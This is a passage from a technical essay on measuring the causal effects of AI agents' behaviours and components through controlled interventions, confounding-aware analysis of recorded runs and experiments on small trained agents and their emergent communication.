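This split is valid because the arrow is on the wall before the agent arrives. Splitting by something the visit affects, such as episode length, would put different kinds of episode in the two arms. An experimenter who tries dozens of splits will also find some opposite effects by chance, so it is best to choose the splits in advance or confirm the effects on fresh episodes.

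Even without a feature to split on, the averages limit how much harm they can hide. Let p₁ be the success rate with the visit and p₀ the rate without it. The share of episodes that the agent loses because of the visit must lie between

max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

If both success rates are 50%, the visit could ruin anywhere from none to half of the episodes, the same range as in Zhang's example. If both are 90%, the visit ruins at most 10% of episodes, because the agent loses only 10% when it makes the visit.

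Finding the exact share requires knowing what would have happened in individual episodes. Joshi and colleagues consider such counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In a simulator that fixes every random draw, the experimenter can run each episode both ways.

The spread of payoffs can also change while the mean stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give an example in which the payoff is U = D + Y, where D is the agent's decision and Y is random noise with a mean of zero. A variable that affects only the spread of Y doesn't change the expected payoff, but it may change how often disasters happen. An experimenter who cares about disasters should compare their frequency in each arm.

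It can help to look at several outcomes separately. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, removed combinations of units from networks and mapped what each unit contributes to the separate parts of the output, such as pixels or words. (A component may also help early in a run and hurt later, which a single figure for the whole run conceals.)

### Usefulness and purpose

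A habit can raise the score even if the agent did not learn it for that reason. Suppose that during training the side room held a coin worth a small reward, and the agent learned to go there for the coin. The designers then remove the coin, lock both doors and install a pressure plate in the side room that unlocks them. The visit is now essential, so the do-contrast is large. But training cannot have favoured the visit for opening the doors, since there was no plate at the time. The habit left over from the dark hall is the reverse case, because training favoured it for the information it gave, but it no longer helps.

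To find out why training produced a habit, the experimenter has to change the training, for example by training new agents without the coin and checking whether they still learn to visit. Even this may not reveal a single purpose. Training adjusts weights that many behaviours share, so a habit can appear as a by-product of some other improvement and then turn out to be useful.

The same caution applies to parts of a network. Fakhar and Hilgetag recount an experiment by Jonas and Kording, who switched off every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for starting particular games. Jonas and Kording called this result "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions that are not specific to any game.

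Saying that an agent *intends* to find the prize by visiting the side room is a still stronger claim. Richens and Everitt describe agents as systems that choose actions they expect to achieve an outcome, and that would adapt if they knew the consequences of their actions had changed. For example, a firm that sets its prices to make a profit will change them when demand changes. To test for intent by this standard, the experimenter should move the arrow to another room, let the agent find this out, and see whether it visits that room instead. An agent that keeps going to the old room may have had a useful habit, but it fails the test. A do-contrast doesn't test this, because it removes the visit without changing the consequences of visiting.

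### Interventions that change too much

An experimenter may change more than the component. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a placebo effect. A drug does nothing for an illness, but patients recover faster because they were given it. Someone who compares them with untreated patients would wrongly credit the drug.

The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock give four conditions that rule out such cases. Let I be the intervention, X the variable it sets (here, whether the agent visits the side room) and Y the outcome.

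1. I is the only cause of X. An agent that finds another way into a blocked room violates this.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Software that blocks the door and also slows the agent's movements violates this.
3. I does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route. A script that blocks the room only on large maps violates this.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y. An intervention that also erases what the agent saw in the hall violates this.

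Assigning episodes to arms at random satisfies the third condition, and a sham intervention checks the second. Following Woodward, we define the effect of X as the difference in outcome between two interventions *in stated background circumstances*, so component A can have an effect of 0 when B is intact and 0.6 when B is missing.

The intervention may also put the agent in a state that it never otherwise enters. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use simple geometry to show how easily this happens. Suppose that the natural states of two neurons fill a circle of radius r around the origin, so that (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural states. If we copy the first neuron's value from (r, 0) into (0, r), we get (r, r). Both values occur naturally, but never together, because (r, r) is r√2 from the centre and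 so outside the circle.

Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't use. In the pernicious case, the network may give the expected answer through a mechanism it never normally uses. They stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by adding pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to find which interventions had succeeded only because of them. In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", the distance from an altered state to the nearest natural one was worse than chance at identifying these interventions.

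A better method was to force later neurons back into their natural ranges and measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. This method was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was abnormal. When Liu and Chen applied it to unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions appeared to depend on abnormal activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one task, for interventions found by an optimiser that was barred from using the directions most likely to carry the relevant information. The danger of relying on abnormal activity therefore seems greatest when a search procedure can select any intervention that works.

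In a test of usefulness, an unnatural state can exaggerate a component's importance, much as spoofing does. It can also make an added component look sufficient when the agent would never use it that way. The measured difference is still correct for the intervention performed, but it may poorly reflect what the component normally does. If deleting the component, setting it to an average value and giving it a value from another episode all produce similar contrasts, the result is less likely to be due to the oddity of any one intervention.

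Some variables are difficult to set cleanly at all. An experimenter can show the agent an arrow, but has no direct way to set whether the agent *knows* where the prize is. Critics have raised this problem about variables such as obesity and cholesterol, and ask what do(x) could mean when nobody can perform it. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, replies that it stands for an ideal intervention, which sets X and has no side effects. The effect of this ideal intervention puts a limit on what real interventions can achieve through X. If I affects Y only through X, and nothing else influences both X and Y, then

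E[Y | do(I)] = Σₓ P(x | do(I)) E[Y | do(x)]

Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time when it knows where the prize is and 50% when it doesn't. An arrow that flashes briefly in the hall informs the agent in 60% of episodes, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. An intervention that works only by informing the agent can't raise the success rate by more than 40 points. If a visit to the side room raised it by 50, at least 10 of those points must come from something else, such as a pressure plate.

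Pearl adds that we can test claims about do(x) indirectly, by checking what they imply for things we can control. If the flashing arrow produced a success rate of 60% instead of 74%, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong. This is a good answer to the charge that do(x) is meaningless, but it helps less with choosing a method, because an experimenter who edits a network to erase one piece of knowledge still has to show that the edit did nothing else.

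### Other tasks and retrained agents

The theory of when a causal result carries over to a new setting goes by the name of *transportability*. In the simplest case, the new population contains the same types of task in different proportions, and the experimenter can reweight the results:

new contrast = Σ_z P_new(z) × contrast(z)

Here z is the type of task. In the dark building, the contrast was +50 points when the arrow was right and −50 when it was wrong. If the arrow is right in 90% of the new buildings, the expected contrast is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = +40 points. If it is right in only 20%, the expected contrast is −30 points.

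This calculation assumes that the contrast within each type is the same in both populations, and that the original test included every type in the new population. The first assumption fails if the new halls have lights that reveal the prize, because then even a correct arrow doesn't help. The second fails if some new buildings have three doors.

Results can also carry over from one intervention to another. If a flashing arrow and a spoken direction both work only by informing the agent, the value of being informed is the same for each, so the experimenter needs to measure only how often the spoken direction informs the agent. Pearl notes that reinforcement learning by itself reveals only the effects of actions the agent tried in training. With a causal model, one can sometimes calculate the effect of an untried action from the effects of tried ones, though Pearl also gives a causal structure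 in which no algorithm can do this.

In a related result, Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings if it makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough range of changes to them. Conversely, an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for finding good decisions after such changes. Their theorems cover only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment, such as classifying images, so they don't apply to an agent that walks through a building and opens doors. One contrast on one set of tasks is also far too little evidence that an agent has such a model.

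Retraining is harder to account for than new tasks, because it can change the agent's own mechanisms. Some of what the experimenter learned may be true of the building and so apply to any agent. If the prize is equally likely to be behind either door and there is no clue in the hall, no agent can do better than 50% without looking elsewhere. But a retrained agent may ignore the arrow, or get the same information another way, as Tian's networks did when they learned without the long-range blocks.

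For a claim about the training method as a whole, suppose that the true contrast varies between agents with standard deviation s, and that the experimenter tests K agents on n pairs of episodes each. The standard error of the average contrast is then roughly

√(s²/K + e²/(Kn))

where e is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair. More episodes shrink only the second term. With s = 5 points and three agents, the standard error can't fall below 2.9 points however long the experiment runs. With twelve agents, the limit is 1.4.

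## What recorded runs can show without intervention

Researchers often have thousands of recorded runs of an agent and no easy way to intervene on it. They can sort the runs by whether the agent did something, such as checking its work, and compare the success rates, but a difference may not mean that the behaviour helped.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 hard tasks and 100 easy ones. It checks its work on 80 of the hard tasks and 20 of the easy ones, with these results:

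| | With checking | Without checking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | +20 points |
| Easy tasks | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | +10 points |
| All tasks | 58 of 100 (58%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | −12 points |

The agent does better with checking on both easy and hard tasks, but checking looks harmful overall because the agent mostly checks on hard tasks, where it often fails anyway. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The same problem affects comparisons between questions on which an agent looked something up and questions on which it didn't.

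If difficulty is the only thing that affects both the decision to check and the result, we can work out what an intervention would do. We take the success rate within each level of difficulty z and weight it by how common that level is among all the tasks:

E[Y | do(C = c)] = Σ_z P(z) E[Y | C = c, Z = z]

An agent that always checks would succeed on 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 90 = 70% of tasks, and one that never checks would succeed on 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 80 = 55%. The true effect of checking is therefore +15 points. The raw comparison is wrong because it weights the success rates by P(z | c), and hard tasks make up 80% of the runs with checking but only 20% of the runs without it. The agent actually checks half the time and succeeds on 64% of tasks, 9 points more than if it never checked.

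In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 recorded runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 software bugs. Earlier studies had reported that failed runs tend to be longer, but when they compared runs on the same bug, failed runs tended to be shorter. They also found that agents that spent more of their steps on validation, such as running tests, succeeded more often.

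This doesn't show that validation helps. To hold the bug fixed, they had to compare different agents, and they found that the underlying language model was the main influence on both behaviour and success, which makes it a confounder. On one bug, an agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet made a single edit, ran several checks and succeeded. An agent built on GPT-4, with the same surrounding software and almost the same number of steps, made 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. Testing probably doesn't explain the whole difference between these two outcomes.

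### When a log is enough

We can read a causal effect from a log if the recorded history contains everything that drove the agent's choice, and if both choices occur in every relevant situation. (Strictly, the history can omit influences on the choice that have no other connection with the outcome, such as a coin toss.)

A difficulty label may not accurately measure how hard a bug is for an agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe 12 bugs that none of the agents fixed, although each needed at most ten changed lines in one file and human annotators had expected it to take less than an hour. An analyst who relied on those labels would group these bugs with the easy ones. If an agent noticed that something was wrong and checked more on such bugs, checking would look less useful than it is.

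The analyst should adjust only for what was settled before the agent's choice, not for everything in the log. The same rule applies when splitting the results of an experiment. It excludes the number of errors left at the end, because the choice can affect that number.

If the agent had checked every hard task and no easy ones, the log would contain no unchecked hard tasks, and recording more runs of the same agent would not help. This requirement pulls against the need for a complete history. A deterministic agent always makes the same choice after the same history, so a complete log of its behaviour never shows both choices in the same situation. Some of the variation has to come from chance. (Experimenters can supply the chance themselves and record the probabilities, which makes the analysis much easier.)

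A language model's next action depends only on its input text and, usually, on some randomness in how it picks words. A full transcript should therefore contain everything that influenced the action except that randomness. But two long transcripts rarely match word for word, so the analyst has to decide which differences matter and may leave out an important one.

If we know nothing about why the agent checks, recorded runs give us only a range for the effect of checking. In the example, the agent checked and succeeded on 29% of all tasks, and did not check on 50%. If we had forced it to check on that 50%, it might have succeeded on none of them or all of them, so its success rate with forced checking is between 29% and 79%. By the same reasoning, its success rate without checking is between 35% and 85%, and the effect of checking is between −56 and +44 points. For any outcome that is simply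 success or failure, this interval is always 100 points wide and includes zero, however many runs we have. To conclude from a log that checking helps on average, we need some assumption about how the agent decides when to check.

### Learning from one's own actions

Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent that learns online, by acting in its environment and observing the results, is in a better position. Its actions depend on what it observes, and since the same program is both acting and learning, the learner has access to those observations. No hidden factor can then influence both the action and the reward. If o is what the agent has observed, a is its action and R is the reward, then

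P(R | o, a) = P(R | o, do(a))

This also holds when the agent sometimes acts at random to explore, provided the learner takes o into account. An agent that could see how hard each task was, but ignored this when it averaged its results, would still conclude that checking is harmful.

Learning online is sufficient but not necessary. A program can learn from recorded games of Go by human masters, because the whole position is visible on the board. In a later version of the argument, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, Schulte and Poupart (2025) state the condition more generally. The learner must be able to execute the policy that produced the data, which means it must observe everything that policy used.

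To show how hidden state breaks the argument, they describe a player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. The player is healthy half the time, and so is the goalkeeper. A healthy player's shot from close range goes in exactly when the goalkeeper is injured, and an injured player never scores. The coach's records include positions, shots and goals, but not the player's health. Half of the recorded shots from close range go in. If the coach orders the player to shoot whenever close to the goal, only a quarter will go in, because the player will be injured for half of them.

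The correct figure is ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼, where the zero is the scoring rate of an injured player who shoots. Schulte and Poupart know this rate because they made up the example. The coach could not learn it from the records, even if they included a medical report for each match, because the injured player never shoots.

Like the coach, someone who analyses another agent's logs often doesn't know what the agent saw. If the log from our simulated building lists only the agent's moves, we can't tell whether a strip of light under the door influenced both its route and its choice of door.

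An agent could also be ignorant of the causes of its own actions. Schulte and Poupart discuss Bareinboim's example of a gambler whose bets depend on how drunk he is. They reply that a computer program has defined inputs, so the causes of its choices are unlikely to be hidden from a learner with access to the program. This seems right for a small agent whose inputs are all recorded, but less so if part of the agent runs on someone else's server and its reasoning isn't logged.

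Even complete online data aren't enough to answer questions asked in hindsight. Suppose the healthy player passes instead of shooting, and the team scores a moment later. We can infer that the goalkeeper was injured, so a shot would certainly have gone in. Beforehand, its chance was 50%. Schulte and Poupart show that this kind of inference needs a causal model of the game as well as the observed frequencies.

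### The same model on the same task

In a *natural experiment*, chance rather than an experimenter assigns the conditions. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for one in the logs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks such as organising files or managing an online shop. Twenty-two language models each attempted every task three times. In 515 of 2,286 model-and-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the different outcomes within a pair.

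The behaviour Lee measured was how closely a run kept to the usual tools. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. If T is the set of tools used in a run and K is this consensus set, then

adherence = |T ∩ K| / |T ∪ K|

A run that uses two of three consensus tools and two other tools has an adherence score of 2/5, or 0.4. Over the 488 pairs with enough data, adherence was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). In Lee's regression, a difference of this size is associated with a success rate 5.3 percentage points higher.

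Lee concludes that straying from the consensus tools causes failure. Lee argues that the three runs differ only in the random numbers used to choose the model's words, and that these numbers have no systematic connection with whether a given course of action would succeed. But the random numbers affect everything the model does in a run, including things unrelated to its choice of tools.

Suppose a model misreads a file early on in half of its runs at a task. After a misreading, it succeeds 20% of the time and tries unusual tools in 80% of runs as it attempts to recover. Otherwise, it succeeds 80% of the time and tries unusual tools in 20% of runs. The unusual tools themselves have no effect on success. The success rate is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32% among runs with unusual tools and 68% among the rest. Despite this 36-point gap, forcing the model to keep to the usual tools would not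 raise its success rate. Holding the model and task fixed removes two important confounders, but early events within a run can still confound the comparison.

Lee tested whether early events were responsible. The gap in adherence was close to zero 10% of the way through the runs and 0.012 at the halfway point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It reached 0.015 at 75% and 0.039 at the end. Lee takes this to rule out a single early mistake as the cause. But the measure records only the names of the tools, so it would not detect that an agent had used the right tool to open the wrong file. That mistake might affect the agent's choice of tools only much later.

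A gap that appears late could also mean that failing lowers adherence. In one of Lee's examples, the task has three consensus tools, for fetching data, writing a file and declaring the task finished. The successful run took six steps. The failed run used the same tools for five steps, then fetched the data in another format and made 32 more calls outside the consensus set without writing the file. Its adherence was low partly because it never wrote the file, which is presumably also why it failed.

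Lee also found that after one call outside the set, the next call was 22.7 points more likely to be outside it, and interprets this as self-reinforcing drift. An agent that is stuck on an error and trying one thing after another would produce the same pattern.

Lee did not intervene on any runs, but estimates that restarting the lowest-adherence third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that the restarted runs would have the adherence of successful runs, but they may go wrong again. The average success rate in the 515 pairs is about 49%, so plain restarts might produce roughly half of the predicted gain, and could do so even if adherence had no effect on success. It is also unclear how a monitor could detect that a run was three quarters finished.

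Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could cause both high adherence and success, and proposes an experiment to test this. The experimenter would copy a run at the 75% point, let one copy continue unchanged and steer the other back towards the consensus tools. This would be a do-contrast whose two arms start from the same saved state. Until someone runs the experiment, the logs show only that adherence and success go together, even when the model and task are the same.

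### Finding behaviours to test

Logs are most useful for finding behaviours that are worth an experiment. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) used them this way in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* before running an experiment. They collected 16 written chains of reasoning per question from each of ten language models and compared chains for the same question. In most models, chains with more reviewing of earlier steps were less likely to reach the right answer, though Claude 3.7 showed the opposite pattern in mathematics. The lower accuracy could mean that reviewing does harm, or that a model reviews more when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

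Feng and colleagues suspected that abandoned lines of reasoning caused the pattern. The share of steps in abandoned lines predicted wrong answers more consistently than reviewing did. When they generated 64 chains per problem and picked the one with the smallest share, accuracy rose by up to 10% on a set of competition problems. Picking chains this way would work even if abandoned steps were only a sign that a chain was going wrong, so they also edited the chains. Deleting the abandoned lines from chains that had led to wrong answers substantially raised accuracy. This is much better evidence that abandoned lines do harm, but it doesn't show whether reviewing does.

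Old logs can also make some experiments unnecessary. Schulte and Poupart describe a method by Zhang and Bareinboim that calculates the range of effects compatible with the logs and uses it to guide an agent's exploration. In the checking example, the logs show that the success rate with forced checking can't be above 79%. If a trial on the same kind of tasks showed that a second model's review brought the success rate to 85%, there would be no need to test whether forced checking does better.

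Many behaviours that correlate with task performance in recorded runs have not yet been tested by intervention. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, agents that more often changed things without inspecting them first tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.37. Skipping the inspection may cause the failures, or weaker models may both skip it more often and fail for other reasons. An experimenter could find out by making the same agent inspect before every change in some runs and, as a sham control, take an equally long but uninformative step in others.

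## Experiments that alter actions and messages in small trained agents

Such behaviours are easiest to test in small agents in simulated worlds, where episodes take little compute and the experimenter controls everything, including the random numbers. The experimental designs carry over to larger systems, though the results may not.

Déletang and colleagues set out an early template. They treated each agent as a black box: they could place it in test environments and record what it did, but they assumed no knowledge of how it had been trained. Using small grid worlds, they worked through six types of question:

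- Does the reward guide the agent, or something that usually goes along with the reward?
- Does the agent remember information internally, or store it in its surroundings?
- Does it succeed on every kind of task in a given class?
- What would it have done in a different setting?
- Which of several possible causal structures produces its behaviour?
- Through which chain of steps does a feature of the world lead to a decision?

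### Moving the pill and pushing the agent

The maze with sand and grass floors, described earlier, illustrates the question about rewards. Moving the pill showed that agent A was not following it, but not what the agent was following instead. Déletang and colleagues suspected the floor, so they set that at random too. Agent A then went to the side associated with the floor in 99.6% of runs on one floor and 98.7% on the other. For agent B, which had trained on every combination, the corresponding figures were 51.5% and 49.7%. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which floor went with which side, but the conclusion is the same either way.)

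The figure 0.996 appears often in these results because the experimenters started from a flat prior when estimating probabilities, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. An agent that succeeds in 250 out of 250 runs therefore scores 251/252, or 0.996.

These manipulations change the maze and record which way the agent turns, so they show what drives a habit but don't directly measure how much it helps the agent do the task. We can estimate what a do-contrast would show if an experimenter made agent A walk to the pill instead of following the floor. Its success rate would hardly change in its training mazes, but would rise from about 50% to nearly 100% across mazes that cover every combination of floor and pill.

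The memory experiment comes closer to a do-contrast. The agent starts at a patch of grass or sand that indicates which end of a T-shaped maze holds the reward, then walks along a wide corridor to the junction. It can see only one tile in each direction, so the cue is out of sight when it has to turn. One agent had a memory layer and the other had none, yet both nearly always reached the correct end. Both also walked along the side of the corridor nearer the reward, which lets an agent without memory succeed by turning towards the wall it is next to.

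After three steps, the experimenters pushed the agent to the opposite wall and then let its policy control it again. Each pair of figures in the table gives the grass cue result first and the sand cue result second.

| | Agent with memory | Agent without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Walked on the reward's side, undisturbed | 98.4% / 99.6% | 99.1% / 98.5% |
| Reached the correct end, undisturbed | 99.6% / 99.6% | 99.0% / 97.7% |
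| Reached the correct end after the push | 99.6% / 99.6% | 10.7% / 0.4% |

Being at its usual wall instead of the opposite one improved the performance of the agent without memory by 88 percentage points after the grass cue and 97 after the sand cue. It did not help the agent with memory, although that agent had the same habit. Recordings of undisturbed runs would not have revealed this difference.

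After the push, the agent without memory went to the wrong end in nearly every run, as we would expect if it was using the wall beside it to choose an end. If the push had simply confused the agent, it would probably have chosen at random and been right about half the time. The 88 and 97 points overstate what the habit adds, because the opposite wall gives the agent false information. An agent with no information would still succeed half the time, and compared with that, the habit adds roughly 50 points. Pushing the agent to the middle of the corridor might have been a more neutral reference condition.

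Testing an agent only on its original tasks can miss failures on altered ones, an issue that also matters for do-contrasts. In one of the other environments, an agent had learned to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room. It succeeded in 98.6% of runs when the experimenters put the reward there, but in 71.1% when they put it in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north.

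In another environment, an agent that had trained only with a locked door always fetched the key, even when the door was open. Preventing it from fetching the key when the door is open should leave its success rate unchanged but raise its discounted return, since it would reach the reward sooner.

### Choosing what to investigate

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that gather information by doing their own experiments. Each episode presents a new network of five variables, one of them hidden. A variable may raise another, lower it or have no effect on it. In each of four steps, the agent sets one of the four visible variables to 5 and sees what happens to the others. The environment then sets one variable to −5 and tells the agent which. The agent picks a variable and receives its value as the reward. Picking at random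 earns −1.25 on average, and just avoiding the variable at −5 earns about 0. To do better, the agent has to work out how the variables are linked.

"Active" agents chose which variable to set, while "random" agents set a randomly chosen one. Dasgupta and colleagues trained eight copies of each and tested them on 1,632 episodes with networks absent from the training set. The active agents earned significantly more reward than the random ones. The same was true when agents could only observe cases in which a variable happened to equal 5, and when the final question was about what would have happened under a different intervention.

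Dasgupta and colleagues trained the random agents separately from the active ones, with random experiments throughout, so the random agents could learn to make the most of haphazard evidence. The comparison therefore measures the advantage of learning to choose experiments over learning to use random ones. It doesn't measure how much worse a trained active agent would do if an experimenter took over its choices. That drop might well be larger than the measured advantage, because an active agent may never have learned what to do when one variable is tested twice and another not at all.

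Dasgupta and colleagues describe the agents' choices as "tailored" and non-random. The comparison with random choices is better evidence for "non-random" than for "tailored". The agent has four steps and four visible variables, and it generally has to test each variable once to find all the links, even without noise. If the random choices are independent, they cover all four variables in only 4!/4⁴ = 9.4% of episodes, and cover 2.7 variables on average. An agent that tested the variables in a fixed order, whatever it saw, would probably also beat random choice. We would need to compare the active agents with this fixed-order agent to find out whether they adapt their experiments to what they have learned so far.

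The agents in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* learned such a fixed order. They imitated an expert that started at a randomly chosen variable, tested the rest in sequence, and then used the results to raise a target variable as far as possible. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue indicated which five were relevant. The agents learned to test only those five, even in combinations they had not seen in training. This shows that they chose tests based on the cue, but not that they used the results of earlier tests to choose later ones.

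The comparison agents in this work had no experimenting phase in either training or testing. They had all of training to find a substitute for it, so their poor results are stronger evidence about the task. The links change in every episode, so no fixed habit could make up for the missing information. Removing the phase only in testing would have put the trained agents in a kind of episode they had never seen, and any drop in reward would have reflected both the lost information and the unfamiliar situation.

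A test-time version of either study could avoid some of this by keeping the experimenting phase and replacing only the agent's choices. One arm would use random choices and another a fixed order. The agent's weights would stay the same, and it would still see the results of four or five experiments.

### Messages that carry information nobody uses

When two agents interact, it can be hard to tell from recordings which one influences the other. Déletang and colleagues give an example in which a red agent and a blue agent step left or right at the same moment. One agent, the leader, chooses its direction at random, and the other nearly always copies it. However many steps are recorded, each agent remains equally likely to be the leader. So the experimenters forced the red agent to step left. If the blue agent then stepped right, the probability that it was the leader rose to 82%. If the blue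 agent stepped left, the probability fell only to 36%, because a leader would also step left half the time.

Messages raise the same problem, as in the games mentioned earlier where agents signalled but did not listen. Lowe and colleagues define *positive signalling* as any statistical dependence between an agent's messages and its observations or actions. *Positive listening* requires that some message m makes the receiver behave differently than a blank message would:

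‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

Here π is the receiver's policy, o is what it observes, and the bars denote a distance between the resulting courses of behaviour.

Lowe and colleagues conclude that an agent can send informative messages to a partner that ignores them because signalling can arise as a by-product of the task and the design of the network. For example, one network might compute both an agent's move and its message from the same intermediate numbers. Training adjusts those numbers so that the agent moves well, and the message may then vary with the move because it depends on the same numbers. These games have no penalty for sending messages, so training does not discourage useless ones.

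Lowe and colleagues found that most of the measures in use at the time detected only signalling. One of them, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, or how much the message reduces uncertainty about that action. Using the *other* agent's action instead gives a measure that can still miss listening. In one of their examples, the payoffs change at random each round and agent 1 always announces its move truthfully. Agent 2 uses the announcement to choose its best reply, which also depends on the payoffs. Averaged over all rounds, agent 2 makes each move equally often after each announcement, so the measure is zero even though agent 2 always listens.

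Their alternative is the *causal influence of communication*. The experimenter fixes the situation, gives the receiver each possible message in turn, and reads off the probability of each action. For one situation, the influence is

Σ_m Σ_a p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))], with p(a, m) = p(a | do(m)) p(m)

where p(m) is how often the sender would send message m in that situation. The experimenter then averages over many situations. If there are two equally likely messages and the receiver's move always depends on which one it gets, the influence is one bit (taking logarithms to base 2). If the receiver ignores its messages, the influence is zero.

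This measure detects an effect on actions, whether or not that effect is useful. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand". A receiver that obeys random messages would meet it, so it makes sense to look at performance as well. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) looks at both, in a task where an agent that doesn't communicate succeeds half the time. As the reward rose above that level, the listener's weights on incoming messages spread out, which suggests that it was becoming more sensitive to them.

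Lowe and colleagues accept a higher reward with a channel than without one as evidence that agents are using it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, cautions that the channel also adds capacity to the network, which might help the agents learn even if they never communicate. This objection is strongest when the agents without a channel were trained separately. Cutting the channel in agents that have already been trained keeps the capacity the same, but it can also mislead. If the sender always sent the same token, the receiver could come to depend on it as a constant input. Silence would then harm the receiver's performance even though the token carried no information. Delivering a message from another episode avoids both problems because the receiver still gets a familiar token at the usual time.

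### Echoes and repairs

Wu and Xiao (2026) use several controls of this kind in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*. They are looking for structures that theories of consciousness treat as relevant, but their design would suit any study of whether agents use a signal.

Two agents play for ten steps. Each has a private state (0, 1 or 2) that it sees only at the start, and a context number. At every step, each agent makes one move that depends on its own state and one that depends on its partner's. The correct move for the partner's state is

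(partner's state + own context + step number) mod 3

so an agent can't do better than chance on it without hearing from its partner. An agent can send one of six tokens or stay silent. The tokens have no meaning until the agents settle on one during training, and in the echo experiments each token costs the sender a little reward.

Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs of agents from different random seeds. Communication raised accuracy on moves that depended on the partner's state from 33.3% to 91.1%. Averaged over both types of move, the gain was only 28.9 points, because the agents moved correctly for their own state 97.5% of the time with or without messages. When receivers got messages from an agent trained with another seed, the average gain was 0.1 points, and the messages lowered accuracy in 51 of 90 such pairings. Each pair had developed its own code, so a token from another pair often indicated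 the wrong state. Messages from another pair would therefore be a poor substitute for a no-message condition.

Wu and Xiao then gave each agent an echo, a copy of what was transmitted that arrives one step after the agent sends a token. During training, noise replaced a quarter of tokens with random ones, so the agent can detect an error when the echo differs from the token it meant to send. Wu and Xiao tested the agent's learned response to such a mismatch.

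To measure this response, the experimenters ran each episode twice with the same random numbers. In one run, the echo matched what the agent had sent at step 2. In the other, they altered the token in the agent's echo but left its partner's copy unchanged. They then compared the probability that the agent would speak at the next step, reading it directly from the network instead of counting how often the agent spoke, to remove another source of noise. They used 5,000 pairs of episodes for each direction of communication and treated each trained pair of agents as one data point.

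A mismatch raised the probability of speaking by 23.1 percentage points, while altering the partner's token in the agent's input had almost no effect. But an agent might respond to any unexpected token on an extra input line, even if the line was unrelated to its own messages. Agents trained with the echo permanently silent did not show the response, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because a silent line lacks the usual variety of tokens as well as the useful information.

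The yoked control separates the two. Wu and Xiao trained ten more pairs whose feedback line carried a token that the same agent had transmitted at the same step of a *different* episode. The tokens, silences and errors were as frequent as before, but they carried no information about the current message. In a fourth condition, agents received their own token and their partner's in random order without labels, so they had to work out which was which.

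| What the feedback contained | Trained pairs | Effect of altering the agent's own token | Effect of altering the partner's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own last token | 10 | +23.1 points | −0.1 |
| Silence | 10 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| The agent's own token from another episode | 10 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Both agents' tokens, unlabelled | 5 | +23.5 points | +7.0 |

The yoked agents had learned to communicate about as well as the others, so their lack of response doesn't reflect a general failure to learn. Wu and Xiao had also decided in advance how to interpret the yoked result. With unlabelled tokens, the agents responded 16.5 points more to changes in their own token than to changes in their partner's (95% interval 9.6 to 23.4), so they could tell the two apart without a labelled line, though not perfectly.

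These agents were trained separately for each condition, so the yoked control shows that the response doesn't *develop* when the feedback is irrelevant. Feeding irrelevant tokens to an agent trained with a real echo would be a different test. That agent would probably see constant mismatches and speak when it didn't need to. Wu and Xiao did make one change to the feedback after training. They replaced the echo with silence partway through an episode, and the response to noise disappeared.

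The size of the response varied a lot between seeds. Wu and Xiao compared ordinary noisy and clean echoes, without forcing a mismatch. A noisy echo raised the rate of speaking by 11.8 points on average (95% interval 4.8 to 18.7), but by only 1.4 points in the least responsive pair. In two of the ten pairs, agents spoke after fewer than 2% of the errors.

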